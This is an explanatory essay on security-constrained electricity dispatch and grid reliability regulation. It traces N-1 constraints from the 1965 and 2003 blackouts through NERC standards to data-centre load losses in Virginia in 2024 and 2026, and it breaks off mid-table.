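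Sending the complete list to the dispatch program would be slow, and most of the constraints wouldn't affect the answer. If a line would carry 200 megawatts after the worst loss and can take 600, its limit changes nothing. A common procedure, which Overbye outlines, alternates between two programs. The optimiser finds a cheap dispatch, contingency analysis tests it, and the optimiser runs again with the violated limits added. Passing too many constraints to the optimiser slows each run, while passing too few means more runs. Dent, Ochoa and colleagues, in *Efficient Secure AC OPF for Network Generation Capacity Assessment*, use a similar method to work out how much new generation a network can accept, adding a limited number of line outages at a time until they have solved the complete problem.

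This shortcut does not weaken security if the final dispatch passes a test against the whole list of contingencies, even if the optimiser used only a few hundred of the constraints. Security could suffer if the process stopped before the dispatch passed that test, or if the list omitted a dangerous contingency.

Even with a complete list of possible losses, the calculation tests only the state in which the grid would settle after each one. The swings after a fault may trigger relays or make generators unstable, so that the grid never reaches that state. Giri describes separate programs that simulate these swings in fractions of a second. They typically check voltage stability every five minutes, but the stability of generators after a sudden disturbance only about once an hour.

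### When no dispatch satisfies every constraint

Suppose demand in the city rises to 1,300 megawatts. Local plants can supply 600 and the N-1 constraint allows 600 from outside, which leaves the city 100 short. The two lines could bring in the missing power, since together they can carry 1,000 in normal operation, but no dispatch can serve everyone and also survive the loss of a line. If the N-1 constraint is strict, the problem has no solution, and the program would return an error when operators most needed an answer.

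Contingency constraints can be unenforceable even when a grid shows no obvious sign of trouble. Overbye has students first solve a 37-node practice grid without contingencies, and the result is fairly dull. When they add the contingency constraints, they find that some cannot be enforced.

The usual way out is relaxation, which means letting the program exceed a limit by some amount $s$ and adding a charge for doing so. For the city, the import constraint and the cost become

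$$R\le 600+s,\quad s\ge 0,\qquad\text{cost}=20R+50G+\pi s+vU.$$

Here $\pi$ is the penalty price for each megawatt above the limit, $U$ is the demand left unserved, and $v$ is the cost assigned to each megawatt-hour of it. The power balance is now $R+G+U=1{,}300$. Let $v$ be \$5,000, which Overbye gives as the current price cap in the Texas market. If $\pi$ is \$1,000, another imported megawatt costs \$1,020 with the penalty included, far less than the \$5,000 assigned to leaving it unserved. The program therefore imports 700 megawatts and serves everyone. Meanwhile, the failure of one line would put 700 megawatts on a line with an emergency rating of 600. If $\pi$ were above \$4,980, the program would instead disconnect 100 megawatts of demand before any line failed.

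Setting the penalty too low causes a different problem. At the original demand of 900, replacing local power with remote power saves \$30 per megawatt-hour. With a penalty of \$25, exceeding the import limit would still save \$5 per megawatt-hour, so the program would do it every hour of the day and the security constraint would provide no protection.

Operators can use different penalties to control which limits the program relaxes first. It makes sense to relax a contingency limit before a normal one, because exceeding a normal limit overloads a line now, while exceeding a contingency limit creates an overload only if something else fails. Operators also need to see which limit the program has relaxed, because the results otherwise look like an ordinary dispatch.

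Strictly speaking, a constraint with a penalty price is a goal with a very large weight. In 1965 the Commission asked for "heavy weighting" of security but gave no figure. A penalty price provides one, so an outsider can at least check it and argue about it. The technique is about as old as practical optimisation of the grid. *Optimal Power Flow Solutions* (Dommel and Tinney, 1968) already used penalty functions, and the reference list in *A review of selected optimal power flow literature to 1993* (Momoh, El-Hawary and Adapa, 1999) includes a 1983 paper by Irving with constraint relaxation in its title.

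### What the blackout caused and what computers made possible

Engineers' histories give some support to the idea that the 1965 blackout put N-1 into the dispatch calculation. Wu, Moslehi and Bose, in *Power System Control Centers*, call the blackout a great impetus for the development of control centres. They quote the official recommendation that these centres use digital computers to provide "a means for rapid checks on stable and safe capacity limits". Giri writes that the blackout made a computerised energy management system a priority for every utility.

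The mathematics started earlier, in 1962, when the French engineer Carpentier added the equations of the electrical network to economic dispatch, creating what engineers now call optimal power flow. This let a program account for where power would go as well as what it would cost. Frank and Rebennack note that the earliest versions did not limit the current on each line, so the 1962 formulation still fell short of N-1.

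Dy Liacco's work also began before the blackout. The Cleveland company approved his project in 1964. Its stated aim was to improve reliability and "especially to minimize system catastrophes". A year of work with the Case Institute of Technology produced a mathematical model for emergencies. The design he presented in June 1966 divided operation into three states. He called normal operation the preventive state, in which the system supplies all customers at the lowest cost while guarding against trouble. This made protection against the next failure part of everyday dispatch. In an emergency, the system saves as much of the load as it can, and in the restorative state it reconnects the customers it has lost.

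He also said that existing dispatch methods did not adequately account for constraints on continuity of service. Computers were already used for economic dispatch, but the security part was missing. His company expected to need two more years of research before it could even specify the computer.

The blackout does appear in the published discussion of his paper. John Linders, a consulting engineer in Cleveland, wrote that it had shown the futility of building massive interconnected systems without this kind of coordinated control. He also complained that very few people had rushed to take responsibility for the load shedding that the Commission recommended. Planners, relay engineers and operators each considered it somebody else's work. The blackout had made the problem urgent, but nobody had yet been given the job or the tools to solve it.

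Dommel and Tinney turned the optimisation into a practical method built on the power flow programs that engineers already had. They worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power in the Pacific Northwest. Alsac and Stott (1974) added outages in *Optimal Load Flow with Steady-State Security*. Their method optimises the controllable quantities, including plant outputs, so that no limit is broken either in normal operation or after any listed contingency. This brought N-1 into the optimisation nine years after the blackout. The work came from a university laboratory in Manchester, and the paper's summary presents it as an extension of Dommel and Tinney's method. The summary doesn't mention the blackout, but a summary of that length would probably leave out the wider motivation, so the omission proves little.

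Corrective action followed in 1987, when Monticelli, Pereira and Granville published a version of the calculation that let plants change their output after a contingency. The same year, *Security analysis and optimization* (Stott, Alsac and Monticelli, 1987) still described on-line security analysis and optimisation as "relatively new". Both papers appeared 22 years after the blackout, which suggests that the blackout was not the main factor in when the method developed.

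Besides being fast, control-centre computers could keep the constraints up to date. The factors $H$ and $L$ change whenever someone switches a line in or out, so a constraint calculated for yesterday's grid may be wrong today. A program can update its constraints only if it receives measurements from across the network. Wu and colleagues describe how utilities built such systems in the 1960s and 1970s, which at first collected readings and operated switches remotely, and later also corrected errors in the data and tested contingencies. The blackout probably had its largest effect here, by giving utilities a reason to pay for the equipment sooner.

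Lower fuel bills gave them another reason. A program that uses the network's actual limits can load the lines more fully than one that uses cautious fixed caps, and FERC notes that better computers and algorithms allowed operators to remove some unnecessary limits and model more constraints. Later, electricity markets needed the same calculation to set prices. In the two-line city, meeting another megawatt of demand costs \$50, while beside the remote plants it costs \$20, and the N-1 constraint accounts for the whole difference. Wu and colleagues describe markets that recalculate such local prices about every five minutes.

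Security-constrained dispatch would probably have arrived without the 1965 blackout, though perhaps later and in fewer control rooms. The histories that give the blackout the most credit were written decades later, and none compares utilities that had suffered a blackout with those that had not. Advances in computing are more likely to have been the main cause of the timing, because the method spread as algorithms and machines became able to handle it. However, companies that had the software did not have to use it while NERC's criteria remained voluntary.

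## The 2003 blackout and the move from voluntary to enforced rules

FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, had software that could test its grid against the loss of each line, but its operators did not use it on the afternoon of August 14, 2003. Shortly after 4 p.m., a cascade that began on the company's lines cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from \$4 billion to \$10 billion. On August 15, the two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. It concluded that if companies had followed the existing rules, which were voluntary, the trouble would have stayed in northern Ohio or never become a blackout.

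### An afternoon in Ohio

At 1:31 p.m. the operator of Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt unit on Lake Erie, tried to raise its reactive power output, which Cleveland needed on a hot day. The unit went past its limit and its protection system disconnected it, so FirstEnergy had to import more power. According to the Task Force's simulations, the grid was still secure at 3:05 p.m. and could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies.

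Two control rooms should have noticed when that stopped being true. One belonged to MISO, which oversaw reliability across the region. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent set of flows and voltages. Contingency analysis then uses that set. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a poor result because its data showed an Indiana line as in service when it was out. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes and corrected the data, but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch.

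Colleagues noticed at about 2:40. By then a tree had knocked out another line, in southern Ohio and outside MISO's area, and the estimator failed again because its data still showed that line in service. MISO had no working contingency analysis until 3:41. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled at 2:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies, but FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to learn what had changed, and no alarm warned them that the program had failed. The server running the program failed at 2:41. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed at 2:54. Computer staff restarted the main server by 3:08 and believed they had fixed everything, but they did not ask the operators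 whether the alarms worked.

Meanwhile the company was losing its main 345-kilovolt lines. Harding-Chamberlin touched a tree at 3:05:41 while carrying 44 percent of its rating. Hanna-Juniper did the same at 3:32:03 while carrying 88 percent, and a tree-trimming crew nearby saw it. Star-South Canton, which had already touched a tree and returned to service more than once that afternoon, failed for good at 3:41:35, at 93 percent of its emergency rating.

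The neighbouring utility AEP called FirstEnergy at 2:32 to ask about the Star-South Canton line, but the operator had seen no alarm and took the report to be wrong or irrelevant. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings. At 3:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that "we've got something seriously sick".

By then the power from the lost lines had moved onto smaller lines around Akron, sixteen of which eventually failed. One of them carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 4:05:55. Its power shifted to Sammis-Star, the last 345-kilovolt line into northern Ohio from the south-east, and pushed that line above 120 percent of its rating. Two seconds later a relay disconnected it.

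Changing the output of power plants could not have solved the problem by that stage. The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in the Cleveland-Akron area, a little over a fifth of the area's total, before the Sammis-Star line tripped. The company had few switches that could disconnect customers remotely, and its operators did not try to cut demand.

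### How the relays spread it

The Sammis-Star line had no short circuit. Its zone 3 relay, the far-reaching backup, measured high current and low voltage and disconnected the line, as it was set to do. Over the next five minutes, thirteen other important lines disconnected in the same way. Some had zone 2 relays, which normally reach only slightly past the end of their own line. Engineers in Michigan had set several of these to reach much further and to act without deliberate delay.

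Detroit and Cleveland now drew their power around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. At 4:10:39, the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. Relays then cut the lines between Pennsylvania and New York, which left the Northeast isolated with too little generation. By 4:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 plants had shut down. Most of New England kept its power, partly because automatic load shedding there acted quickly enough.

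The Task Force was certain that the relays made the blackout much larger and faster, though it did not blame them for starting it. It estimated that without them the overloaded lines might have lasted 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, and operators might have used that time to shed load. This is partly a guess about how people would have behaved, and FirstEnergy's operators had already missed an hour of warnings. But by about 3:45 their shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, so extra time after 4:06 would have been more useful than the earlier hour had been.

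In 1965 a backup relay had also disconnected a healthy line, at Beck, and the Federal Power Commission had asked companies to review such settings as conditions changed. Utilities had acted more fully on the commission's advice about load shedding, but the result did not suit the emergency in Ohio because Cleveland's automatic load shedding responded to low frequency. As long as the city was connected to the rest of the eastern grid, its frequency stayed close to 60 cycles a second however far its voltage fell. When the Sammis-Star line disconnected, frequency across the eastern grid rose slightly. The load-shedding relays eventually dropped about 1,750 megawatts, more than the 1,500 that would have prevented the blackout, but almost five minutes too late.

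### Rules broken, rules nobody could apply, and rules nobody had written

NERC's operating policies already contained the N-1 criterion and required operators to return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes of a loss. After the Harding-Chamberlin line failed, the loss of either Hanna-Juniper or the Perry plant would have pushed another line past its emergency rating. FirstEnergy therefore had until about 3:35 to reduce the flows, but did not do so. NERC listed this first among seven violations by FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM. FirstEnergy had also failed to warn its neighbours and to use its analysis tools, while MISO had monitored the grid with outdated data.

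FirstEnergy's operators broke the 30-minute rule without knowing that it applied, because they did not know they had lost a line. Operators can't reliably keep the grid within a limit if they are wrong about its current state. They were unaware partly because the company had broken rules requiring it to maintain equipment that would alert them. The company had had trouble with automatic contingency analysis since 1995, so it ran the analysis only by hand, and it did not do so after losing Eastlake 5. NERC's policies also lacked detailed requirements for contingency analysis and for testing control-room systems.

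Even a fully informed operator who used all 30 minutes could have been too slow, because Hanna-Juniper failed 26 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin, and Star-South Canton failed less than ten minutes after that. The 30-minute allowance is reasonable if a second loss is unlikely to follow so soon. NERC noted in its own final report of July 2004 that, in calm weather and with the trees properly cleared, the chance of losing these three lines at random in such a short time would have been extremely small. But the trees had not been properly cleared, which left all three lines with the same weakness.

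No NERC standard set a minimum distance between trees and lines. FirstEnergy trimmed on a five-year cycle and flew over each line twice a year, which was within common industry practice. Its outage record also showed no sign of a problem, because trees had caused no lasting outage on any of the three lines since at least the start of 2001. At one site, investigators found that someone had recently removed a fourteen-year-old tree from the middle of the strip the company was supposed to keep clear.

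Other limits existed but were poor. For many of its ratings, FirstEnergy assumed that a wind of 6.3 feet per second would cool the wires, but the wind near Akron that afternoon was between 0 and 2 feet per second. In 1999 the company had lowered the minimum voltages it allowed around Cleveland and Akron. NERC found that the company had disclosed the change in filings to FERC and that nobody had challenged it. No binding rule specified how much load a backup relay had to tolerate.

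The two inquiries disagreed about how much the low voltages mattered. The Task Force listed FirstEnergy's failure to understand its voltage problems first among its four groups of causes. NERC counted something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, and it put the voltage problems on a separate list of deficiencies. Yet it found that voltage might have collapsed that afternoon if the Perry plant had shut down. NERC's test is better for explaining this blackout, but rules based only on its list of causes would have left Cleveland exposed to a different one. The test also excluded the relays, which acted too late in the sequence to count. The industry eventually wrote rules about both voltage and relays.

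### What earlier inquiries had already recommended

The Task Force compared the 2003 blackout with seven earlier events: the 1965 blackout, the New York City blackout of 1977, a West Coast blackout in 1982, two more in the West in 1996, one in the upper Midwest in 1998, and a near voltage collapse on the mid-Atlantic grid in the summer of 1999, which caused no outage. It found eight factors that the 2003 blackout shared with at least some of these events. Earlier investigators had recommended remedies for most of those factors.

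| Shared factor | What earlier inquiries advised | What happened in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines touching trees | Check the land under lines after good growing seasons, and trim before there is a problem | Trees disconnected three main lines in 36 minutes |
| Overestimating the reactive power that generators can supply | Test generators' limits in the field and report changes | Eastlake 5 disconnected when its operator asked for too much |
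| Operators unable to see the whole system | Install a display board showing line loadings and outages | FirstEnergy had no such board |
| Operating outside safe limits | Restore security within the allowed time after each loss | FirstEnergy did not reduce flows after 3:05 p.m. |
| Poorly coordinated protection | Keep updating relays as the system changes | Backup relays disconnected fourteen important lines that were overloaded |
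| Poor communication | Free operators from unrelated duties in an emergency | FirstEnergy did not tell its neighbours that it was in trouble |
| No automatic safety net | Install automatic load shedding, and controls that let an operator drop a large block at once | Cleveland had no adequate load shedding triggered by low voltage |
| Inadequate training | Give operators practice on a full-scale simulator | FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training |

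The recommendations that investigators published before 2003 are stronger evidence than resemblances between the accidents, which are easy to find after the fact. The main new features of the 2003 blackout were that a company's control-room computers failed without an adequate backup and that no one could see across several regions at once.

The repetition occurred partly because NERC and some of its regional councils had no systematic way to track whether anyone had carried out earlier recommendations, as NERC acknowledged. The Task Force made 46 new recommendations, the fifth of which was to track their implementation.

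### A minimum distance for trees

NERC's board moved cautiously at first. In February 2004 it told its regional councils to collect reports of lines touching trees, and said it would consider a clearance standard once it had the results. The Task Force wanted enforceable standards with penalties immediately. FERC sent Congress its final report on vegetation management in September 2004, according to *Power Blackout*, the agency's dated list of its follow-up work.

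NERC's board adopted the standard, FAC-003-1, in February 2006. It covered lines of 200 kilovolts and above, as well as lower-voltage lines that a regional council considered critical. Each owner had to set a clearance for crews to leave when they trimmed, with an allowance for growth, and a minimum clearance to maintain at all times. The minimum could not be shorter than the distances in an engineering guide for people working near live wires.

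A later version, which FERC approved in 2013, replaced the minimums set by owners with a table based on voltage and altitude. For a 345-kilovolt line near sea level, the minimum was about 3.2 feet. These distances came from an equation for how far electricity can jump through air, and FERC told NERC to test the equation's assumptions. The tests showed that the distances were too short, so regulators raised the minimum for that line to 4.3 feet in a 2016 revision, without waiting for another blackout.

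The distance applies wherever the wire may hang or swing while the line operates within its rating. An owner who trims to exactly 4.3 feet on a cool spring day will break the rule in August, when the wire hangs lower, so crews have to cut much further back. Owners must also inspect their lines every year and complete their annual plan of work. A tree inside the minimum distance is a violation even if it has not caused an outage.

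FAC-003 is a duty of companies. No dispatch program contains it, though the program's limits on line flows depend on it.

### How much load a relay must tolerate

In the same February 2004 decisions, NERC's board told owners to check the zone 3 relays on every line of 230 kilovolts and above. The Task Force wanted the review to include important lines at lower voltages, and zone 2 relays set to act like zone 3. Some owners had already reduced the reach of their relays, including Consumers Power, which maintained the Michigan lines with the far-reaching zone 2 relays and lowered their setting from 88 ohms to 55. At the same voltage, each line could then carry 60 percent more current before a relay disconnected it.

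The binding standard, PRC-023-1, took longer. NERC's board adopted it in February 2008, and FERC approved it in March 2010, more than six years after the blackout. It applied to lines of 200 kilovolts and above, and to selected lines between 100 and 200 kilovolts. Owners can choose among several criteria. Under the main one, a relay must not disconnect a line carrying 150 percent of its highest seasonal rating, even if voltage has fallen to 85 percent of normal. The test uses the rating for a duration close to four hours and assumes a fixed mix of ordinary and reactive power.

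Let $Z$ be the apparent impedance that the relay measures (voltage divided by current), and $Z_r$ its value at normal voltage and rated current. At the standard's test point,

$$\frac{|Z|}{|Z_r|}=\frac{0.85}{1.5}\approx 0.57.$$

The relay must therefore leave the line in service until the apparent impedance falls below about 57 percent of its value at full load. Just before Sammis-Star disconnected, it was carrying about 120 percent of FirstEnergy's rating, and the voltage at its Star end was 90.8 percent of normal. The apparent impedance was therefore $0.908/1.2$, or about 76 percent of its full-load value. A relay that met the new standard would probably have kept the line in service then. The comparison is rough, because relays also respond to the mix of ordinary and reactive power, and the line was carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day.

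Relays that tolerate more load, as the standard requires, detect fewer distant faults. An owner that relied on them to detect such faults, as Ontario Hydro did at Beck, may have to install another kind of backup.

PRC-023 governs device settings, but its threshold is a multiple of the line's rating, a numerical operating limit. If the owner's rating is wrong, the relay setting will be wrong too. The Task Force had found that companies calculated ratings in very different ways and had asked for enforceable standards for those calculations as well. NERC's FAC-008 and FAC-009 required owners to document their method, calculate ratings consistently with it and share the results with the people who run the grid.

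When FERC approved PRC-023, it also told NERC to write a standard for relays that disconnect lines during power swings that the grid would have recovered from on its own. PRC-023 did not cover that problem.

### From peer pressure to penalties

NERC could not fine FirstEnergy for any of its violations. Until 2007, NERC relied on peer pressure and on companies' interest in one another's reliability. Its annual budget of \$13 million came from regional councils, which depended on dues from the companies they oversaw. The councils did most of the checking, with varying thoroughness, and confidentiality rules kept NERC from receiving details of which companies had broken which rules. A company that failed an audit did not have to correct the problem.

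After the blackout, NERC gave FirstEnergy until June 30, 2004 to complete a set of changes, which included becoming able to cut demand around Cleveland and Akron by 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes. If a company ignored such an order, NERC could only ask government regulators for help. The Task Force's first recommendation was therefore that Congress make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. Bills to do this were already before Congress, 37 years after the Federal Power Commission sent it a draft reliability law.

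President George W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on August 8, 2005, almost two years after the blackout. The act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under this section, FERC certifies one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once FERC approves them. FERC chose NERC for this role in July 2006. Canadian provinces make the standards binding under their own laws.

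NERC submitted 107 standards. In Order 693, issued on March 16, 2007, FERC approved 83 of them, including FAC-003-1, and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. FERC held back the other 24 until it had more information. The 83 became enforceable on June 18, 2007. Companies then had to obey some standards that FERC considered incomplete, but the alternative was to leave much of the grid under voluntary rules for years longer.

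The maximum penalty was \$1 million per violation per day. Within that limit, NERC's guidelines set a range based on how much risk the broken requirement was meant to control and how badly the company broke it. The range began at \$1,000 for a minor violation of a low-risk requirement.

Order 693 also turned the N-1 criterion and the 30-minute rule into enforceable duties of grid operators. A dispatch program can help them comply by including contingency constraints, but the operators are responsible whether or not it does. One of the approved standards, TOP-004, required operators who entered a state for which they had no valid limits to treat it as an emergency and return to proven limits within 30 minutes. This requirement helps operators who recognize that they are in such a state. FirstEnergy's operators thought their screens were working, so they would also have needed a warning that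 the alarms had failed.

Congress did not give NERC or FERC the power under section 215 to order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line, even where no dispatch can serve every customer securely.

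## Later grid failures and the new kinds of limit they added

Since 2007, NERC has been able to fine companies for breaking its standards, but it cannot fine them over something the standards do not cover. In several large failures, some before 2007 and some after, the rules did not cover the main hazard, or engineers had modelled it wrongly.

One response to a failure is to tighten an existing limit. If the rule is $x\le b$, where $x$ is something that people already measure, such as the flow on a line, tightening it only lowers $b$. Regulators did much the same when they increased the minimum distance between a tree and a 345-kilovolt line from 3.2 feet to 4.3, since owners already had to keep track of that distance.

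A failure may instead reveal that the safe flow depends on a second quantity, $y$, that nobody had been monitoring. The limit on flow then changes from $x\le b$ to $x\le b(y)$. Before anyone can apply the new rule, somebody has to define $y$, install equipment to measure it and make a particular company responsible for reporting it.

### Five failures from 1977 to 2025

On July 13, 1977, lightning disconnected two 345-kilovolt lines north of New York City that shared the same towers. A second strike 18 minutes later disconnected two more, and the city was dark about an hour after the first strike. Guarding against the loss of one line at a time makes sense if lines fail independently. If each of two lines fails in one hour out of 10,000, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in ten comes from lightning that hits a shared tower and disconnects both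 lines, they coincide once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often. NERC's planning standard now treats two lines on the same towers as a single loss. New York also added a rule that when thunderstorms approach the city's supply lines, operators run the grid as if one loss had already happened. Here $y$ is the weather, and the rule does reach the dispatch program, as lower limits on the flow towards the city.

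The western grid failed on August 10, 1996, while carrying large exports of hydroelectric power from the Pacific Northwest to California. Lines sagged into trees, and generators at the McNary dam disconnected while supporting the voltage. Power swings then grew until the grid split into four parts, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Operators had been running the grid in a state that nobody had studied. When engineers later simulated the event with their standard model, the swings died away, because the model overstated how well the generators and their controls would support the grid. Western utilities began testing generators against the model, and NERC later made such tests compulsory. Under another rule, TOP-004, operators must leave an unstudied state within 30 minutes. Both changes made it more likely that $b$ was the right number, but neither lowered a particular limit or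 added a quantity.

In August 2016 the Blue Cut Fire repeatedly short-circuited transmission lines in southern California. After one of these faults, solar plants cut their output by almost 1,200 megawatts, although the relays on the lines had worked properly. The cause was software in the inverters, the devices that turn a solar panel's direct current into alternating current. Many inverters misread the distorted wave during the fault as a collapse in frequency and disconnected at once. Others stopped producing because their makers had designed them to do so when the voltage was low. The rules for generators did not specify how, or for how long, an inverter should measure frequency before disconnecting.

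The inverters lacked ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for it in 2019. FERC approved a binding standard, PRC-029-1, on July 24, 2025, almost nine years after the fire, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026). Rules about data took even longer. FERC told NERC to write them in October 2023, and approved standards for modelling these plants in February 2026, in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026).

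In February 2021 extreme cold in Texas froze power plants and gas wells at the same time. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to shed up to 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the utilities cut off some facilities that supplied gas to power plants. More than 200 people died. Planners had allowed for plants failing one by one, but the cold disabled many at once, much as lightning had disabled the lines in 1977. Investigators had recommended protecting plants against cold after a freeze in 2011, but nobody had made it compulsory. FERC approved two cold-weather standards on February 15, 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. One requires grid operators to account for critical gas facilities in their emergency plans, and the other requires them to prepare for forecast cold. A companion standard requires each plant owner to calculate an extreme cold temperature for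 the site from local weather records. NERC (2024) then put before its board a standard, TPL-008-1, that requires planners to test the transmission network against extreme temperatures. The rules now include temperature as a quantity, but NERC has no authority over the companies that produce the gas.

Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, because voltage went too high. Blackouts usually involve low voltage, as in Ohio in 2003. A European expert panel found that rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised voltage further and disconnected more generators. Most Spanish wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not adjust it when voltage changed. When they cut their output, they also absorbed less reactive power, which raised voltage further. Operators already monitored voltage, and in June 2025 Spain's regulator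 approved a revised operating procedure that lets these plants help control it by adjusting their reactive power to hold a target voltage.

### Data centres that disconnect themselves

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the area served by Dominion, a utility that covers much of Virginia. The utility had set the line's controls to reconnect it automatically three times from each end, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not, and the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as they should, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand still disappeared from the grid. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, all of it came from data centres whose own controls had switched them to backup power, and no utility equipment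 had disconnected them.

Servers tolerate voltage dips badly, so data centres have backup supplies that take over instantly. In the commonest designs, batteries carry the load for a moment and the site returns to the grid as soon as voltage recovers. Another design uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to reconnect it by hand. Many sites also count the dips. If a site sees a certain number within a certain time, typically three in a minute, it moves to backup power and stays there until somebody switches it back. With $t_k$ as the time of the $k$-th dip, such a site leaves the grid when

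$$t_k-t_{k-2}\le 60\text{ seconds}.$$

On July 10, the third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

Both controls worked as designed. Reconnecting a line restores service after a passing fault, and counting dips protects servers from an unreliable supply. When one device broke, together they caused the loss of as much demand as a large power station can meet. Operators had also been unable to see the relay setting that started the 1965 blackout, but the utility owned that relay, whereas the counting rules belonged to customers, whom NERC did not regulate.

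Losing demand pushes frequency and voltage up, the opposite of losing a generator. Frequency rose to 60.047 cycles a second and voltage to 7 percent above normal. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power. Nobody else lost power. NERC was concerned mainly about growth in this kind of demand, because planners had prepared the grid for losing large generators but not for losing so much demand at once.

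### What NERC and FERC did before the largest event

NERC published its review on January 8, 2025, six months after the event. It advised utilities to obtain models of how large customers respond to faults, to study how much demand a fault could remove, and to consider such losses when they set automatic reconnection. The review left open several questions, including whether NERC should register large customers at all and how to define a large load. On February 17, another 1,500 megawatts or so of demand left the grid in Dominion's area.

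In September 2025 NERC issued a Level 2 alert, a set of recommendations that companies must reply to. The replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, a NERC category that includes data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC (2026) noted that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses. In January 2026 NERC published a second review, about cryptocurrency mines dropping off the grid during faults, and in February it held a technical conference.

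On May 4, 2026, NERC followed with a Level 3 alert, its highest level, listing seven "Essential Actions". NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) explains that companies have no duty to take these actions and face no penalty for ignoring them. They only had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3. For several of the alert's questions, companies could answer that they had no plans to change their requirements.

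The alert applied to transmission owners, planners and grid operators, but not to the data centres themselves. Recipients were to collect data on each site's backup supplies and protective settings, test new sites before they start operating, and install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a fault. Transmission owners were also to work with data centres "where possible" to improve ride-through within the equipment's limits.

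Another action could eventually affect dispatch. Planners were to identify faults that might remove enough computational load to break their planning criteria, add those losses to the contingency list, and tell the operators who balance supply and demand how large they could be. The reserve constraints that followed from 1965 guard against losing generation. A matching constraint for lost demand would be

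$$\sum_i \min\!\left(P_i-P_i^{\min},\; r_i\,\tau\right)\;\ge\; L,$$

where $L$ is the largest sudden loss of demand on the list, and $r_i$ is now how fast plant $i$ can lower its output. Take two plants producing 500 and 200 megawatts, with minimum outputs of 100 and 50. Given enough time, they can drop by 550 megawatts between them. If a fault could remove 600 megawatts of data centres, the program would have to run a different mix of plants or the operator would need another way to absorb the surplus. The alert did not prescribe this constraint, but operators could not write one without the figure for $L$ that it asked planners to provide.

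On June 18, FERC told PJM to look for gaps in how it assessed large customers, and expressed concern that PJM's tariff (its binding terms of service) contained no ride-through requirement. On July 16, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. NERC had already promised to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

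### The loss of July 22, 2026

Six days after that order, at 7:56 a.m., part of a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, which accompanies Wharton (2026), gives Dominion's preliminary explanation that badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. Relays cleared the fault within a twentieth of a second. The line's controls then tried to reconnect it, and within 24 seconds of the first fault about 2,970 megawatts of data centres had moved to backup power. With less power flowing, voltage rose, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to leave the grid. Demand in Dominion's area fell 22 percent, from 17,448 megawatts to 13,579.

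The controls tried to reconnect the line about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault. In July 2024, the four attempts came after 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. This line was still following nearly the same schedule eighteen months after NERC had advised utilities to consider data centres when setting these controls. Dominion reported that the controls had worked as designed. The similar timing suggests that dip-counting again caused much of the first loss, though the company has not confirmed this.

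Frequency reached 60.092 cycles a second, a rise about twice that of 2024. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that day that PJM's exports to its neighbours jumped from about 2,100 megawatts to 5,300 and that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM's operators reduced power plant output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while a NERC standard allows 30. The data centres returned within half an hour. The event was the largest of its kind that PJM had ever seen, and it caused no blackout, but a larger one is possible. The two main clusters of data centres in northern Virginia have peak demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts.

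Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, told members that data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. According to PJM, he compared them with the solar and wind plants whose inverters had once done the same. Each data centre has a good reason to disconnect early, because staying connected puts its own servers at risk and it bears little of the harm that disconnecting does to the grid. Voluntary guidelines are therefore less promising here than they would be if the hazard threatened the company taking the precaution.

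### The rules now before FERC

The drafts that NERC published in August 2026 would register the owners and operators of computational load sites that use 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, describes three new standards:

| Draft standard | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Utilities set connection requirements and study each new site. Owners supply data on when the site disconnects and how it recovers, and update the data at least every 13 months. |
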